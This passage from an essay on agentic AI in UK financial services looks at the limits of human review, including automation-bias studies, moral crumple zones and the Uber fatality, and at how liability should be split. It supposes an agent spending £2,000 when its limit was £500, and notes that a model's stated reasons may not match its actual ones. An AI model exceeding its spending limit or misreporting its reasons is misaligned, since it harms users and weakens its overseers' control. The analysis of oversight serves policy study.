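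A recently bereaved man who asks to sell everything may need someone to ask how he is. Mills accepts that firms may still need people for complex or sensitive cases, and Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) highlights the regulators' call for clear thresholds at which a machine defers to a person. But software may be better than a tired adviser at finding one clause about a guarantee in an 80-page pension document. The hard part for both the adviser and the software is recognising an exceptional case. A software agent that misses a client's confusion will not refer him to anyone, so the firm needs other ways to find these clients, such as letting anyone ask for a person at any time.

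**Explaining a decision.** An agent can usually give a clear explanation immediately, which is enough for most questions. A client who disputes a decision needs more, because the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that affected its choice. Somebody has to examine the records, and somebody with authority has to be able to admit that the firm was wrong. British data protection law already lets people challenge significant decisions that software alone made about them and ask for a human to intervene.

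Compensation has to come from the firm or its insurer, whether a person or a program decides the claim. Nobody needs to approve a straightforward payment. If a program failed to harvest tax losses for 700 clients, another program can work out what each of them lost and pay it the same day. But a person from outside the team that runs the system should review refusals, because the firm saves money by refusing and may be relying on the same system that made the mistake.

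### Can people review every decision?

The CMA wants businesses to have a person "in the loop, actively checking" an agent's decisions. Suppose a firm pays someone £40 an hour to review its clients' accounts, and each review takes six minutes. Each review costs £4, so reviewing an account every month would cost £48 a year. A client with £10,000 who pays an annual fee of 0.25% brings in only £25 a year. The firm would have to raise its fee, turn small clients away or hurry the reviews.

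In six minutes, a reviewer could read a summary of the client's circumstances and the recommendation, but probably not the whole conversation. If the agent never asked about credit card debt, any such debt will be missing from the summary, and the reviewer will have no reason to object.

Reviewers also defer to the system, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggestion supposedly made by an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

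| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment was small and involved images rather than savings. Nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a firm would tolerate. The experiment therefore probably understates the risk, since a reviewer who sees one error a week has even less reason to stay alert.

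Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They all diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model available. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. This was another small study, but its subjects had more preparation than most firms give their reviewers.

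Even a fairly good reviewer can do harm. Suppose the agent gets 100 of the 10,000 accounts wrong. The reviewer catches 60 of them but also mistakenly overrules 2% of the 9,900 good recommendations, which is 198. The firm now has 238 clients with bad advice instead of 100. Review reduces that number only if the reviewer overrules fewer than about 0.6% of the good recommendations. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Reviewing every ordinary case will therefore become less useful as the systems improve.

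People are more useful if the firm chooses their cases carefully. Mills recommends matching the level of human control to the risk and to whether an action can be reversed. The firm could spend half an hour on each of 500 accounts with large transfers, old pensions or signs of distress, which would take 250 hours. It could spend another 20 hours checking a random sample of 200 ordinary accounts for problems that the selection missed. The total of 270 hours is about a quarter of the original time, and each difficult case gets five times as long.

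The firm should also test the reviewers, because it cannot claim that human review is an effective safeguard until it has measured how often they catch bad recommendations. It can slip 50 recommendations it knows to be bad into their normal work and count how many they catch. If they catch 20, the detection rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Asking reviewers to write down their own view before they see the agent's may also help, though it takes longer.

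In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that people could not perform the oversight most of them demanded. He argued that the policies could make matters worse by giving faulty systems an appearance of safety and shifting blame to front-line staff. He recommended that an agency show, before using a system, that the system is suitable and that any proposed human oversight works.

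### Is it fair to blame the reviewer?

Suppose an employee reviews 80 recommendations a day, at six minutes each, and on average fewer than one a day is bad. After months of approving good advice, he approves a transfer that makes a client lose her pension guarantee, and he is easy to blame because his name is on the form.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared a person who takes the blame for an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, but this person protects the system and the company behind it. The person blamed may have had very little control over what happened.

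In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety operator in the driving seat had been looking at her phone. American investigators identified her inattention as the immediate cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when they monitor an automated system. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault because she could have watched the road, but Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly.

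The UK has chosen a different rule for self-driving cars on public roads, making the person in the driving seat and a company each answerable for what they can control. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the company answers for how an authorised car drives while it is driving itself, and the person is generally immune from prosecution for that driving. The person must still take over when the car properly signals her to.

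By the same principle, it is fair to hold a firm's reviewer responsible if he had the information to spot the error, enough time to consider it and real authority to stop the transaction. If he approved 80 files without opening any of them, he has failed at his own job, and the FCA's conduct rules require ordinary staff in most financial firms to use due skill, care and diligence. If the file did not mention the guarantee, or if his manager would have reprimanded him for falling behind, most of the fault lies with whoever designed the review. The Senior Managers Regime helps because it directs the regulator's attention to that person.

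None of this should affect the client's claim. She is owed the same compensation whether the reviewer was lazy, overworked or absent.

### The user's share

The user also chose the agent, gave it access to her account and told it what to do. British financial law includes a general principle that consumers should take responsibility for their decisions, and under the Consumer Duty firms are supposed to give them the information they need to do so.

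How much responsibility a user should bear depends on what she could reasonably have known and controlled. The fact that she chose the agent is a weak reason to blame her. Mills reports that about 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but that few people realise they would lack the usual formal routes to compensation. Someone who doesn't know this protection is missing hasn't agreed to go without it. She also can't test the agent on 3,000 cases before she installs it.

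Her answers and instructions are better grounds for reducing her damages. If she tells the agent that she has no debts when she owes £10,000, it cannot take the debt into account. A court that found both sides at fault might award her £700 of a £1,400 claim. Ignoring a plain warning can also reduce her damages, as in the pension case, unless the firm should have realised that she was in no state to decide.

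Suppose a user allows an agent to spend up to £500 on a birthday present, and it spends £2,000. She should bear the first £500 if the present is what she asked for, even if she regrets it. The other £1,500 is outside her instructions, so the deployer should answer for it. British banks normally have to refund payments their customers did not authorise, but hers might argue that she authorised this one by connecting the agent to her account. The FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on. The bank could stop the payment much more easily if it could see the £500 limit as well as the agent's request.

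The user has least control when the agent acts continuously, because she sees each decision only afterwards, if at all. A deployer might send her a monthly log of 900 small transactions and argue that she accepted all of them by not objecting. At six seconds each, checking them would take an hour and a half, and most people would not do it. A firm cannot reasonably expect its customers to find the errors in such a log if paid reviewers miss errors in work they are trained to check.
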